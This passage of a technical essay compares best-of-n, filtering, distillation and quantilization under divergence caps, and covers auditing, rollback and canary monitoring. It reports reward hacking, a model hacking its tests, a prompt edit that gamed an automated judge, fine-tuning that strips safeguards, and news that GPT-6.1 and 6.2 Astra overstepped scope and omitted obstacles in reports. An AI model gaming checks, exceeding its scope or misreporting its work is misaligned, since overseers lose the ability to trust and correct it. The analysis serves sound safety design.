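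The upper limit applies to any policy built from the comparisons. If a reward model trained on one dataset filters demonstrations, guides fine-tuning and then selects among samples, the three stages together have the same data limit as one stage. Adding a stage uses more of the departure budget without adding information about what people want. The developer can raise the limit by collecting new comparisons or using another source of information, such as whether a customer's router worked after a call.

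Aouad and colleagues tested how gains depend on the amount of data. A reward model with 70 billion parameters supplied the gold score and labelled up to 300,000 pairs of answers to 1,000 prompts. They trained smaller reward models, with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, on 600 to 300,000 of these pairs. They then drew 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts from a language model, ran best-of-n with each reward model, and recorded the highest average gold score at any n.

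This peak rose roughly in line with the square root of ln M. For the smallest reward model, that curve accounted for 99.2% of the variation in peak scores, compared with 80.3% for a curve based on √M and 57.1% for a straight line in M. When noise reversed a third of the labels, the square-root-of-log curve still accounted for 94.7% to 96.3%. The exponential tilt gave similar results to best-of-n.

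The evidence for the square root is weaker than it looks from these figures. With the smallest reward model, a curve based on ln M alone explained 99.0% of the variation, and when that model's labels were noisy, it explained slightly more than the square-root curve. The two curves have almost the same shape over this range of M, although the square root fit better for the larger models with clean labels. In addition, the researchers increased M by adding prompts, so the amount and variety of data rose together.

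This experiment didn't train a policy. Best-of-n and the tilt both reweighted existing answers from an unchanged model, so the results don't cover the extra divergence that PPO used in Gao and colleagues' experiments. The gold model's scores replaced human judgments, and its scores for individual prompts weren't exactly normally distributed. The theory also assumes the qualities of different answers are unrelated, whereas a real reward model can learn about many similar answers from one comparison. The factor p is only a rough allowance for this, and nobody has measured it for a real task, so a designer can't calculate the limit in advance.

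### Using a second score

A second source of information can make the same departure budget more productive. Suppose true quality is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and two reward models each report quality plus a random error of the same size. The errors are independent of quality and of each other. The designer allows a maximum ratio of 64 and can spend it in these ways:

| Use of the budget | Average gain in true quality |
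|---|---|
| Best-of-64 on one score | 1.66 |
| Best-of-8 on the first score, then best-of-8 on the second | 1.76 |
| Best-of-64 on the average of the two scores | 1.91 |
| Best-of-64 on a perfect score | 2.34 |

The expected maximum of 64 standard normal draws is 2.34. The gain from selection is this number times the correlation between the score and true quality, which is 1/√2, or 0.707, for one noisy score. Averaging the two scores halves the error variance and raises the correlation to 0.816.

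In two-step selection, best-of-8 on the first score gains 1.01. The remaining candidates vary less in quality, so best-of-8 on the second score adds only 0.75, for a total of 1.76. Using the first score in both steps would give the same result as best-of-64 on that score, which gains 1.66. The 0.10 difference comes entirely from the second score's errors being separate from the first's.

The two-step system also has a lower KL divergence than best-of-64. The scores partly disagree, so its divergence is between 2.41 nats, the sum of the two stages measured separately, and 3.17 nats, the divergence of best-of-64. It still gains more than best-of-64 on one score.

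Averaging works best here because errors in one score can be offset by the other before the system discards any candidate. The two-step method is useful when the second score isn't available during training or takes too much compute to apply to every candidate. For example, a help desk could use a fast reward model to pick one answer from each of eight groups of eight, then have a slower model check those eight answers.

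The advantage depends on independent errors. If the errors had a correlation of 0.5, best-of-64 using the average score would gain 1.77 instead of 1.91. Two reward models trained on the same comparisons would probably share many errors, such as a preference for long answers. The example also assumes that errors are normally distributed and unrelated to quality, so it can't produce overoptimization. In practice, gains could fall as n rises.

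### Paying for samples or for training

Best-of-n can draw its samples in parallel, so the customer doesn't have to wait n times as long, but the developer still pays for all n samples on every request.

A larger model is another way to use the same compute. Nakano and colleagues compared combinations of model size and n and found that a moderate amount of selection was usually efficient. For small, medium and large compute budgets, they chose best-of-4 with 760 million parameters, best-of-16 with 13 billion and best-of-64 with 175 billion. From the smallest budget to the largest, n grew 16-fold while the model grew 230-fold. They also found that RL helped somewhat when inference compute was more limited.

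Distillation moves the compute used for selection into training. In *BOND*, Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues (2025) base their method on the fact that best-of-N is, apart from ties, an exponential tilt whose score is the logarithm of an answer's rank, with a penalty strength of 1/(N − 1). Because of the logarithm, moving an answer from the 1st percentile to the 10th raises its score as much as moving it from the 10th to the 100th. They conjecture that this emphasis on avoiding bad answers makes reward hacking less likely.

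The method estimates an answer's rank by comparing its score with those of a few other answers to the same prompt. In the summarization experiments, 16 were enough for training. The training objective combines two directions of KL divergence. One trains the model to cover everything that best-of-N might return, and the other trains it to avoid answers that best-of-N would rarely return. Using both brought the model close to best-of-N in both respects.

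Training with a large N would take a lot of compute, so Sessa and colleagues repeatedly distil the best of a small number of samples, such as two. Each round starts from the model the last round produced, so if every round distilled perfectly, six rounds of best-of-2 would match best-of-64. In their summarization experiments, this gave essentially the same trade-off between reward and divergence as distilling a larger N directly. But the reward kept rising with more rounds, so a designer who limits divergence from the original model has to decide when to stop.

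Variational best-of-n, by Afra Amini and colleagues (2024), has the same aim. It estimates how rewards are distributed and, as Bagirov and colleagues describe it, updates the model accordingly. Distillation doesn't always capture the full gain, as when RAFT fell short of best-of-32. A distilled model also lacks best-of-n's guaranteed limit on the maximum ratio.

Whether distillation saves compute depends on the number of requests. If training costs C, scoring costs s, and both are measured in units of one generated answer, best-of-n costs n·(1 + s) per request and the distilled model costs 1. They break even after

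C / (n·(1 + s) − 1) requests

In a hypothetical example, training the distilled model takes as much compute as generating 10 million answers, and scoring an answer takes a tenth as much as generating one. Best-of-64 then uses the compute of 70.4 answers per request, while the distilled model generates just one. Distillation therefore saves the compute of 69.4 answers per request, and after about 144,000 requests it has saved as much as training used. A help desk would reach that point in about two weeks at 10,000 requests a day, or in about nine and a half months at 500 a day.

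Distillation needs many more requests to break even when n is smaller, about 1.3 million for n = 8 and 8.3 million for n = 2. Training compute matters just as much. If training took as much compute as generating 1 million answers instead of 10 million, the break-even point for n = 64 would fall to about 14,400 requests.

The designer can also distil best-of-8 and then use best-of-8 on the distilled model, which ideally matches best-of-64. The next table gives the total compute in millions of answers, assuming that either kind of distillation takes 10 million.

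| Method | 100,000 requests | 1 million requests | 10 million requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-64 on the base model | 7.0 | 70.4 | 704 |
| Distil best-of-8, then best-of-8 | 10.9 | 18.8 | 98 |
| Distil best-of-64 | 10.1 | 11.0 | 20 |

At a million requests, the mixed method uses almost three-quarters less compute than best-of-64. It also lets the designer use a different score for the final choice, as in the two-score example. These figures apply only if the reward model stays the same. A developer who replaced it every 100,000 requests would have to repeat the distillation each time, and would use less compute by selecting from the base model instead.

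Some methods reduce the compute needed for selection by rejecting poor candidates before they are complete. *Learnable Chernoff Baselines for Provable Inference-Time Alignment* (Madhow, Liang and colleagues, 2026) presents one for diffusion models, which produce an output through a series of small revisions. After each revision, a separate value model predicts the final reward. The sampler accepts a proposed revision with a probability that depends on how the prediction compares with a baseline, and otherwise proposes another.

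An exact version would set the baseline at the highest possible reward, so it would reject most proposals. Madhow and colleagues instead learn a lower baseline suited to the current stage of the output. This accepts proposals more often but adds a small error to the final distribution, and the user can adjust this tradeoff.

In a toy problem where the base model earned a reward about once in 1,000 attempts, the method needed 5.5 times the compute of a single sample. Exact rejection sampling needed 69 times as much, and best-of-n needed about 39 times as much for a comparable result. In another test, a language model with 8 billion parameters was asked for a three-sentence story whose sentences began with A, B and C. Best-of-2 earned an average reward of 0.893 out of 1, while the method earned 0.885 with 40% less compute and 0.917 with 20% less.

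These comparisons leave out the compute used to train the value model. In a test with varied prompts, that model had about 82 million parameters and was trained on answers to 410 prompts. The experiments used only diffusion models, though the theory also covers models that generate one token at a time.

More efficient sampling also removes the link between compute and departure from the original model, both of which depend on n in best-of-n. In the toy problem, the new method used 5.5 times the compute of one sample to achieve about as much as best-of-39, so its compute is a poor guide to how much more likely it made the rewarded outputs. A designer using such a method has to limit the departure separately.

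## Inspecting and undoing the optimization at each stage

Suppose the help desk learns after six months that its reward model overrates padded answers, including the one with a step that wipes the customer's settings. By then, the help desk has perfectly distilled best-of-8 into the language model's weights and also runs best-of-8 on every request with the same reward model. The numbers for the three invented router answers show how much each remedy would achieve.

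| State of the system | Padded answers | True quality |
|---|---|---|
| Both stages running (the same as best-of-64) | 73% | −6.43 |
| Selection switched off | 15% | 1.05 |
| Selection off, earlier weights restored | 2% | 1.74 |

Setting n to 1 takes effect on the next request and removes most of the harm, but the trained model still gives the padded answer about seven times as often as the base policy. Restoring the earlier weights removes that excess. The remaining 2% comes from the demonstrations, so removing it requires changing them and retraining.

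Wahi sorts optimization methods by what they change: a model's weights, the selection among its outputs, or the text of a prompt that the system reuses. Wahi ran no new experiments on language models to support this framework. The table adapts the comparison and adds filtering, whose effects also end up in the weights.

| What the developer changed | What an auditor can examine | What remains unknown | How to undo it |
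|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | The rule, the kept data and the rejected data | What the model learned from the kept data | Retrain, then repeat every later stage |
| Weights | Copies from before and after training | Which outputs became much likelier | Restore the earlier copy |
| Selection | n, the scorer, every candidate and its score | Whether the scores were right | Set n to 1 |
| Prompt | The old and new text | How the edit affects other requests | Restore the old text |

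### Selection logs and prompt edits

A complete selection log holds the eight candidates, their scores and the winner for each request. At 10,000 requests a day and about 1,200 characters per answer, the log grows by roughly 100 megabytes a day, which is easy to store.

Once the help desk has a better reward model, it can rescore the logged candidates, find the requests where a different answer would have scored highest, and contact those customers. It can also estimate how a smaller n would have performed by taking the best of two or four randomly chosen candidates from each logged set of eight. It can't tell from the log what best-of-64 would have returned, because the system drew only eight candidates per request.

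The log also doesn't show why an answer scored highly, because a reward model is a trained network whose weights are as hard to read as those of the model it scores. If all eight candidates repeat the same outdated instruction, the log contains no better answer that would make the mistake noticeable.

Switching selection off doesn't help customers who have already lost their settings. It also doesn't change models that have already learned from the selected answers. Wahi points out that distillation can make selected behaviour persist in the weights. If the help desk has been saving winning answers as training data, it has to trace every model trained on them. Wahi therefore recommends keeping scorer versions, prompt versions and the origin of the training data alongside the candidate logs.

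Prompt edits are the easiest changes to read, and anyone can compare the old and new text and restore the old version immediately. But a one-line edit can change behaviour much more than a long one, so reading an edit is no substitute for testing it. In a production system that Wahi describes, a prompt edit raised an automated judge's approval of the system's stated reasons from 23.1% to 80.0%. The edit had adopted the judge's preferred vocabulary, and the system's precision at identifying defects didn't change. This result comes from one system and doesn't show whether prompts are more or less vulnerable to this problem than weights.

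A prompt edit can also use up part of the departure budget unnoticed. Best-of-n makes any output at most n times as likely as it was under the model that draws the candidates, but that model includes its current prompt. After an edit, the designer no longer knows how far the system departs from the original base policy.

### Restoring a checkpoint

A checkpoint is a saved copy of a model's weights. At two bytes per weight, a 7-billion-parameter model takes up 14 gigabytes, so most developers can keep a copy from before each stage of training. Restoring that copy reverses the stage exactly, but it also discards everything useful the model learned during the stage, because the good and bad changes are mixed in the same weights.

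An auditor with copies of the model from before and after training can calculate how much more likely any answer has become. This works well for answers the auditor already suspects, but it doesn't reveal the ones nobody has thought to check.

Some fine-tuning methods leave the original weights unchanged and train a small set of added ones. Deleting the added weights restores the original model, so this kind of fine-tuning is almost as easy to switch off as selection. The added weights are no easier to interpret, though.

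A developer who doesn't want to lose a whole training run can train the model further to correct the fault, but there is some evidence that such corrections are shallow. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reviews safeguards added after pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from general text, and reports that further fine-tuning has consistently undone them within several hundred steps. It also quotes an earlier finding that fine-tuning usually adds a thin "wrapper" over capabilities that remain in the model, so a little training on a related task can revive them.

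Later training can undo earlier training even when nobody intends it to. O'Brien and colleagues tested circuit breaking, which scrambles a model's internal response to a harmful topic, and found that it quickly stopped working when they fine-tuned the model on a standard dataset of ordinary text. These results concern dangerous knowledge, but if they also hold for habits such as padding, a help desk that trained its model not to pad could see the padding return after a routine update.

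In September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, a model designed to complete tasks without human help. According to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns*, OpenAI's head of safety systems said that the model gave up less often on hard tasks but fell short on staying within its authorized scope and on telling users what it had done. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen ‘GPT-6.1 Astra’ Over Safety Failures*, which relays a Wall Street Journal report, adds that OpenAI planned to keep the "base architecture" for more reinforcement learning towards later GPT-6 models. That phrase could mean the model before it acquired these faults, in which case OpenAI planned a rollback, or the faulty model itself, in which case OpenAI planned to try to train the faults away.

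OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, but Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) doesn't identify the model's starting weights. According to OpenAI's safety documentation, quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the new model is similar to GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting its work. This resembles one of the complaints about GPT-6.1, but the public record doesn't establish that GPT-6.2 Astra inherited the behavior from that model.

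### Undoing a filter

Filtering leaves the most readable record of any training method, since an auditor can rerun the rule and read what it rejected. Outsiders can seldom do this. O'Brien and colleagues note that several leading developers have mentioned removing harmful material from pretraining data, but none has given precise details of what it removed, how much, or how it checked the result. O'Brien and colleagues published their own code and models but withheld their dataset of filtered pretraining data as a precaution. Even a complete record wouldn't show everything the model learned, because demonstrations that pass the filter can carry hidden traits, as happened when honest programs taught a model to hack its tests.

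The compute needed to undo a filter depends on which data was filtered. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) estimate in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* that fine-tuning typically takes less than 1% of the compute of the original training. A developer who filtered only the fine-tuning demonstrations can therefore start again from the pretrained model with relatively little compute, but undoing a filter on the pretraining data means repeating the whole pretraining run. In both cases, the developer also has to repeat any later training stages, because those stages started from the filtered model.

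Adding the missing data afterwards would take much less compute, and O'Brien and colleagues tested how well that works. They filtered out text related to biological threats, then trained language models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens. They measured the models' knowledge with WMDP-Bio, a public set of multiple-choice questions on harmless topics that stand in for dangerous ones.

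The filter first flagged every document that contained at least two keywords from a list. The stronger version removed all flagged documents, which made up 8.42% of the main pretraining data and 9.36% of the data for a shorter final phase. The weaker version treated the main data the same way, but in the final phase a small classifier reviewed the flagged documents and removed only 4.96% of that phase's data. The classifier used about 0.83% as much compute as training the model.

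The filtered models did about as well as an unfiltered one on unrelated topics but much worse on the threat-related questions. When they had to judge each possible answer without seeing the others, they did no better than chance.

O'Brien and colleagues then tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning for 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens of threat-related scientific text. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this training as models protected by the best safeguards added after pretraining. Fine-tuning on ordinary text, which had quickly disabled circuit breaking, left the filtered models' threat-related scores unchanged.

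The attack was still fairly small. It took about 17 hours on two graphics processors, and O'Brien and colleagues accept that anyone who can run 100 steps can probably run thousands. They expect good data to be harder to obtain than computing power, since the WMDP datasets and tests reportedly cost over $200,000 to produce. The models were also small by current standards and had not been trained to follow instructions. A better attack might have recovered more.

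This durability is a drawback for a developer who filtered out too much, because a little extra training won't easily restore what the model would have learned. Supplying the missing information in the prompt partly solves this, since the filtered models could answer questions about the missing topic when given a passage containing the answer. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a company hosting a filtered model could give trusted users access to a database on the topic and withhold it from everyone else. However, a model with a web search tool may find the same passages for anyone. Circuit breaking made the models worse at using such passages, but none of the defences tested withstood fine-tuning and supplied passages together.

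Filtering out knowledge seems to work better than filtering out behaviour. O'Brien and colleagues found that models another group had trained on data filtered for harmful content didn't consistently resist fine-tuning better than unfiltered ones. They suggest that precise facts come from a few documents, so removing those documents removes the facts. A tendency such as rudeness or willingness to help with harmful requests doesn't depend on precise knowledge, so a model can acquire it in many ways.

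An outcome filter mostly changes tendencies, so if the explanation is right, its effect should be less durable than a topic filter's. The designer could then undo that effect with further training, but so could anyone else who has the weights.

### Raising n

Anyone who can turn selection off in the configuration can also strengthen it, for example by raising n from 8 to 512, without new data or training. If ties are rare, this change raises the KL divergence from 1.20 to 5.24 nats and the maximum ratio from 8 to 512, but the model's weights don't change.

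The change might look like an improvement to anyone watching the proxy score. Wahi gives a numerical illustration with five possible outputs, in which the reward model greatly overrates the two rarest. Applying best-of-n to those numbers gives these results:

| n | Proxy score | True quality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| 8 | 0.78 | 0.68 |
| 64 | 0.93 | 0.35 |
| 512 | 0.99 | 0.12 |

At n = 8, selection more than doubles true quality. At n = 512, the proxy score is almost at its maximum of 1, but true quality is well below the base policy's. The probabilities are invented, so the table doesn't show how often this happens in real systems.

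Replacing the scorer can do harm even if n stays the same, because a hostile scorer can make harmful answers up to n times as likely. Suppose one base answer in 1,000 is harmful. A scorer built to find harmful answers would return one 0.8% of the time at n = 8, 6.2% at n = 64, and 99.3% at n = 5,000.

Users can also run selection themselves. Someone who asks the same question 64 times and keeps the reply they like best is using best-of-64, whatever n the company has set. If the company already returns the best of eight, the two rounds of selection together can make an answer up to 512 times as likely as it is under the model that draws the candidates. To prevent this, the company would have to limit repeated requests.

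How much these risks count against selection depends on who controls the model. A company that runs the model on its own servers can protect n and the scorer with the same access controls as the weights. But if anyone can download the weights, they can choose any n they have the compute for. They can also fine-tune the model, and the evidence on safeguards suggests that a few hundred steps may be enough to remove restraints added in training. Moving the optimization from selection into fine-tuning would therefore give little protection against them. The developer also couldn't recall the model, because there is no way to roll back every copy of publicly downloadable weights (*International AI Safety Report*, quoted by O'Brien and colleagues).

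### What an audit of the weights misses

An auditor who inspected only the weights would find identical files at n = 1 and n = 512. Davidson and colleagues estimated in 2023 how much additions such as inference-time selection could improve a finished model. Their measure, the compute-equivalent gain, is the factor by which a developer would have to increase training compute to get the same improvement without the addition.

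In one example that closely resembles best-of-n, a second model, called a verifier, rated 100 candidate solutions to each mathematics problem, and the system submitted the highest-rated one. This improved performance on that benchmark as much as increasing the training compute more than 26-fold would have. Setting up the method took about 0.05% of the original training compute, but answering each problem took about 200 times as much compute as before.

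Combining methods could increase the gains. Fine-tuning a model on carefully cleaned scientific and technical text improved its performance on mathematics benchmarks as much as using more than 67 times the training compute would have. When the system also generated many solutions and submitted the most common answer, the improvement on two of the benchmarks was equivalent to using more than 2,000 times the training compute.

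Davidson and colleagues took these figures from other researchers' results and had little confidence in any single estimate. A gain on mathematics problems also doesn't make a model as generally capable as one trained with 26 times the compute. They still concluded that evaluators should consider what later additions might enable a model to do, and suggested a safety buffer, so that protective measures start before a model reaches the level of capability considered hazardous.

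A more recent case shows how much a score can depend on software outside the weights. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports a score of 99.9% on the reasoning benchmark ARC-AGI-3 with a special harness (the software that connects a model to a test). Elbadil's *جدل GPT-6 Astra*, an Arabic-language news report, gives 62.7% for the same model with a standard, neutral harness. The harness isn't a form of best-of-n, so the 37-point gap doesn't measure what selection can add. But an auditor who tested the model with only the standard harness would have greatly underestimated what it could do with the special one.

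An audit of a system that uses inference-time selection has to cover the system's settings and how it runs. The auditor can record the number of samples per prompt (n), the scorer's version and a checksum of the weights, then compare how many answers the model generates with how many the system delivers. Going from 8 to 512 samples would multiply the generated text by 64, which would be hard to hide from whoever pays for the compute. The comparison is less reliable for systems that stop generating poor candidates early.

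Wahi also describes a test that examines only outputs, so it can monitor a trained model or a selection system equally well. The tester adds a canary, a question whose official answer is deliberately wrong, so that ordinary reasoning shouldn't produce it. If the system gives the official answer anyway, it may have gained access to the answer key. The test can raise false alarms, for example when the question is ambiguous, and it may miss an exploit that appears only on certain questions.

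Detecting a problem is useful only if someone has the authority to act on it. Wahi treats monitoring and authority as separate design choices and recommends deciding in advance how to respond. The help desk could automatically set n to 1 when complaints about erased settings pass a set threshold, and leave the slower decision about restoring a checkpoint to its engineers.

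## Four ways to spend the same cap, compared

Suppose a designer caps the maximum ratio at 64 for a task in which the system gives one answer per request. One reward model gives every answer a different score, and training reproduces its target perfectly. Under these idealized assumptions, simple arithmetic shows what each way of spending the cap achieves. The designs are:

- Best-of-64 leaves the base policy unchanged and returns the highest scorer of 64 answers.
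- The tilt on rank fine-tunes the base policy towards an exponential tilt that uses an answer's rank, t, in place of its score.
- Filter-and-select trains an imitator on the best eighth of the demonstrations, then returns the best of eight answers from that imitator.
- The quantilizer picks at random from the top 1/64 of the base policy's answers.

An answer's rank is the fraction of the base policy's answers that score no higher than it does, so the base policy has a mean rank of 0.5. A design's mean rank is also its win rate against the base policy when the same reward model scores both.

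| Design | Mean rank | KL (nats) | Answers from the top 1/64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-64 | 0.9846 | 3.17 | 63.5% |
| Tilt on rank | 0.9844 | 3.16 | 63.2% |
| Filter-and-select | 0.9861 | 3.28 | 65.6% |
| Quantilizer | 0.9922 | 4.16 | 100% |

Best-of-64 has a mean rank of 64/65, by the win-rate formula n/(n + 1). The tilt multiplies the base probability of each response by exp(ct), where t is the response's rank, and rescales. The ratio of tilted to base probability is highest at the top rank, where it is almost exactly c, so the cap allows c = 64. The formulas of Gui and colleagues then reduce to a mean rank of 1 − 1/c and a divergence of ln c − 1.

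After filtering, ranks run evenly from 7/8 to 1. The best of eight samples is on average 8/9 of the way up that range, at 71/72. The filter's divergence is ln 8, or 2.08 nats, and best-of-8 adds 1.20, for a total of 3.28. The quantilizer's ranks run evenly from 63/64 to 1, so they average 127/128, and its divergence is ln 64, or 4.16 nats.

### How the choice of measure changes the ranking

Under the ratio cap, the quantilizer gains most. Its answers rank, on average, about half as far from the top as those from best-of-64. If quality is normally distributed and the reward model measures it perfectly, the quantilizer's answers average 2.51 standard deviations above the base average, compared with 2.34 for best-of-64.

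The order changes if the designer instead caps KL divergence at 3.17 nats, the amount best-of-64 uses, and adjusts the other designs to match.

| Design at 3.17 nats | Mean rank | Maximum ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Best-of-64 | 0.9846 | 64 |
| Tilt on rank, c = 65 | 0.9846 | 65 |
| Best 13.9% of demonstrations, then best-of-8 | 0.9845 | 57 |
| Quantilizer, top 4.2% | 0.9791 | 24 |

A ratio cap limits only the largest ratio, so a design that makes some good answers less than 64 times as likely leaves part of the cap unused. The quantilizer makes every answer it keeps exactly 64 times as likely. KL divergence averages the log ratio over all returned answers, so it is wasteful to boost an answer that barely made the cutoff as much as the best one. Best-of-n and the tilt instead give larger boosts to higher-ranked answers.

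The choice of measure therefore partly decides the allocation. A designer who fears rare harms has reason to use a ratio cap, because it limits how much likelier any harm can become, and a ratio cap favours filtering. For any split that keeps the best 1/a of the demonstrations and then draws b answers, with a × b = 64,

mean rank = 1 − b / (64 · (b + 1)), and KL = ln 64 − (b − 1)/b

Moving from b = 64 to b = 8 closes only about a tenth of the remaining gap to the top rank. Most of the improvement comes from the last few steps. Keeping the best 1/32 and then using best-of-2 gives a mean rank of 0.9896 and uses 3.66 nats.

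A higher mean rank helps only if the highest-ranked answers are good. If padded answers fill the top 1/64 of the reward model's ranking, the quantilizer always returns one, while the other designs return one about two-thirds of the time. If padded answers fill only the top 1/1,000, every design returns one between 6.2% and 6.4% of the time. So at the same ratio cap, the quantilizer offers no extra protection against rare scoring errors.

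### Producing the same distribution in different places

In *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) separate two decisions that designers often make together: which distribution of outputs a system should have, and how to produce it. They point out that a system can fail because its target distribution is wrong or because it approximates a good target poorly. Fine-tuning and selection at inference are both ways of approximating a target, so the target doesn't determine which to use.

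A designer can produce each distribution in the comparison either way:

| Distribution | In the weights | At inference |
|---|---|---|
| Best-of-64 | Distil best-of-64 | Draw 64 answers and return the best |
| Tilt on rank | Fine-tune on rank with a KL penalty | Use Best-of-Poisson with 64 draws on average |
| Filter-and-select | Filter, then distil best-of-8 | Draw until eight answers pass the top-eighth cutoff and return the best |
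| Quantilizer | Imitate the best 1/64 of demonstrations | Draw until one answer passes the top-1/64 cutoff |

All the methods in the right-hand column use an average of 64 draws. With that average, the formulas of Khalaf and colleagues give Best-of-Poisson a mean rank of 0.9844 and a divergence of 3.16 nats, both matching the tilt's values to the precision shown. *Universal Bounds for Self-Normalized Kullback-Leibler Estimation* (2026) describes soft best-of-n as another way to approximate a tilt using only draws from the base and their scores, and treats measuring the resulting departure from the base as a separate problem.

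To quantilize at inference, the system has to know the cutoff score for each request. If it doesn't, it can use Sriraman and Block's rule and pick at random from the top 1/64 of a batch. With 64 draws, this is best-of-64. With 640 draws, it picks from the top ten and reaches a mean rank of 0.9914, still within the ratio cap. Sriraman and Block also prove that, for some policies with a maximum ratio of M, any method of choosing among the candidates needs at least about M draws to match the policy, ignoring logarithmic factors, even with a perfect scorer.

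If two systems give every answer the same probability for every request, they have the same average quality, risk of harm and divergence from the base model, whether selection happened in the training data, in the weights or at inference. The designer should therefore choose where to apply selection based on how accurately training would reproduce the target distribution, which evaluator's errors each stage would exploit, how much compute each option would take, and how easily someone could inspect and undo the selection.

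### If training is imperfect

A trained quantilizer would have to keep more than 98.5% of its ideal gain in mean rank to beat best-of-64 on an unchanged base policy. In the example with normally distributed quality, it would have to keep about 93% of its ideal gain in quality, and training often loses more than the remaining 7% or so.

*Verify, Act, Distill* (Hiratsuka, Yamamori and Morimoto, 2026) measured the loss in robot policies that turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. The policy proposed eight movement sequences at a time, a separate verifier scored them, and the simulated robot followed an average weighted towards the high scorers. For each of 40 tasks, the researchers ran ten attempts this way and trained a small set of added weights on the successful ones. As a control, they trained the policy on its successes without the verifier. The table gives success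 rates on new attempts.

| Policy | One candidate | Eight candidates |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 54.1% | 76.4% |
| Trained on its own successes | 63.7% | 80.8% |
| Trained on successes from eight-candidate runs | 70.6% | 82.3% |

Distillation kept about 74% of the gain from using eight candidates. Training on ordinary successes also produced more than half of that retained gain, so the verifier was responsible for only part of the improvement. Using eight candidates again after training raised the average further, but 10 of the 40 tasks had worse results than with eight candidates from the original policy.

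The starting policy was deliberately undertrained, which left more room for improvement. With a better-trained policy, distillation raised single-candidate success only from 83.2% to 86.2%. The n-fold limit on the maximum ratio doesn't apply here, because the average of eight movements can be a movement that the original policy would almost never make.

For language models, Gui and colleagues found that imitating best-of-n answers barely improved on the base model. They got a substantial gain only when they also trained on the worst answer in each batch.

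Training on selected answers can also work better than selecting answers at inference. In *Self-Verified Distillation*, Lee and Liang (2026) had language models answer questions in mathematics, science and programming, then check their own answers. They kept an answer for training only if it passed three kinds of check, each repeated several times, with no failures. For a model with 4 billion parameters, training on these answers raised accuracy on new tests by 16.7 points in mathematics, 11.1 in science and 8.3 in programming. In most settings, training also worked better than using the same checks only at inference, even though the trained model needed just one call per question.

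The trained model did better than the selection process, which a perfect copy of that process could not have done. The model must therefore have learned something that carried over to new questions. That is good for quality, but it means the fraction of answers kept doesn't limit how far the model moved in training. Checking the answers also mattered, since in programming, training on unchecked answers made the model worse than it was at the start.

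Best-of-n is the better choice when the designer needs the ratio cap to hold, because imperfect training can exceed it. Suppose a training error raises the probability of some harmful answer from one in 100 million to one in 10,000. The ratio for that answer is then 10,000, regardless of what the filter was supposed to allow. A designer who cares only about average quality can try both training and best-of-n and keep the better one.

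### If outcomes depend on luck

Luck is a bigger problem for designs that filter demonstrations by outcome than for the others. If the model can observe the luck before acting, as in the outage calls, the maximum ratio can rise far above the filter's nominal limit.

The designer can instead use the outcomes to train a scorer. A scorer that learns from both failures and successes can estimate how often an action works, which averages out the luck. In the earlier game with two levers, an imitator trained only on winning runs pulled the better lever two-thirds of the time. Best-of-2 with an accurate scorer would pull it three-quarters of the time, and a larger n would raise that to nearly 100%.

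The scorer may still be badly wrong about actions that appear only a few times in the records, but best-of-n limits how much more likely such an action can become. Best-of-n is therefore the better choice when luck affects outcomes, provided that a scorer can judge candidates before the system acts. If it can't, the designer can still filter demonstrations within groups that faced similar conditions.

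### If a second evaluator is available

With one reward model, filter-and-select gains less than the quantilizer under the same ratio cap, but a second evaluator can reverse that order. If two scores measure quality with equally large, independent errors, as assumed earlier, keeping the best eighth on one score and then using best-of-8 on the other gains about 1.83 standard deviations of quality. With a single score, the quantilizer gains 1.77 and best-of-64 gains 1.66.

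Averaging the scores is still better when both are available at the same stage, and a quantilizer using the average would gain 2.05. Filter-and-select is suited to cases where one evaluator scores recorded outcomes and the other scores proposed answers.

The second evaluator can measure something other than quality. The caution penalty of Yu and colleagues, for example, measures how unusual an answer is. *Best-of-Tails* uses the reward model's own scores as extra evidence. For each request, it estimates how the candidates' scores are spread near the maximum. If very high scores are rare, it selects almost as aggressively as best-of-n. If many candidates score near the maximum, it moves towards weighting them in proportion to their scores, because aggressive selection would then be more likely to exploit errors. In tests of mathematics, multiple-choice reasoning and human preference, it generally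 did better than rules with a fixed degree of caution. A rule like this suits inference because the system can examine each new batch of scores before deciding how aggressively to select.

### If there are very many requests

If a model will serve many requests, training the selection into the weights is the better choice, because the compute saved on each request eventually exceeds the compute used in training. However, the quantilizer needs a lot of data. To train on 10,000 demonstrations after keeping the best 1/64, the developer has to collect 640,000. Filter-and-select needs only 80,000 but generates eight answers per request. A developer who can't collect that many demonstrations can distil best-of-n from the model's own samples.

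The compute might also be better used to improve the base policy. *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (2026) plans pretraining and repeated sampling under a single compute budget, and concludes that the best plan is to overtrain, which means training a model on more data than would be efficient if pretraining were the only use of compute. Improving the base policy uses none of the departure budget, because the designer measures departure from the improved policy, but the improved policy still needs its own safety checks.

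### A decision procedure

A designer can make the decisions in this order:

1. Choose the measure. A ratio cap suits rare, severe harms, while a KL cap suits gradual drift in ordinary behaviour. If the worst hidden loss is bounded, *when to use quantilization* argues that either taking the best-scoring action every time or plain imitation can be preferable to quantilizing.
2. Test the score on a sample of base outputs whose true quality is known. If the higher-scoring outputs aren't better, spend nothing and imitate.
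3. Set the cap from the harm that is tolerable and the harm that the base already causes, then choose the distribution that gains most under it.
4. Start with selection at inference if a scorer can judge candidates before the system acts. Move the selection into the weights once the scorer has stopped changing and the number of requests justifies the training.
5. Measure the finished system against the original base policy, counting every stage.

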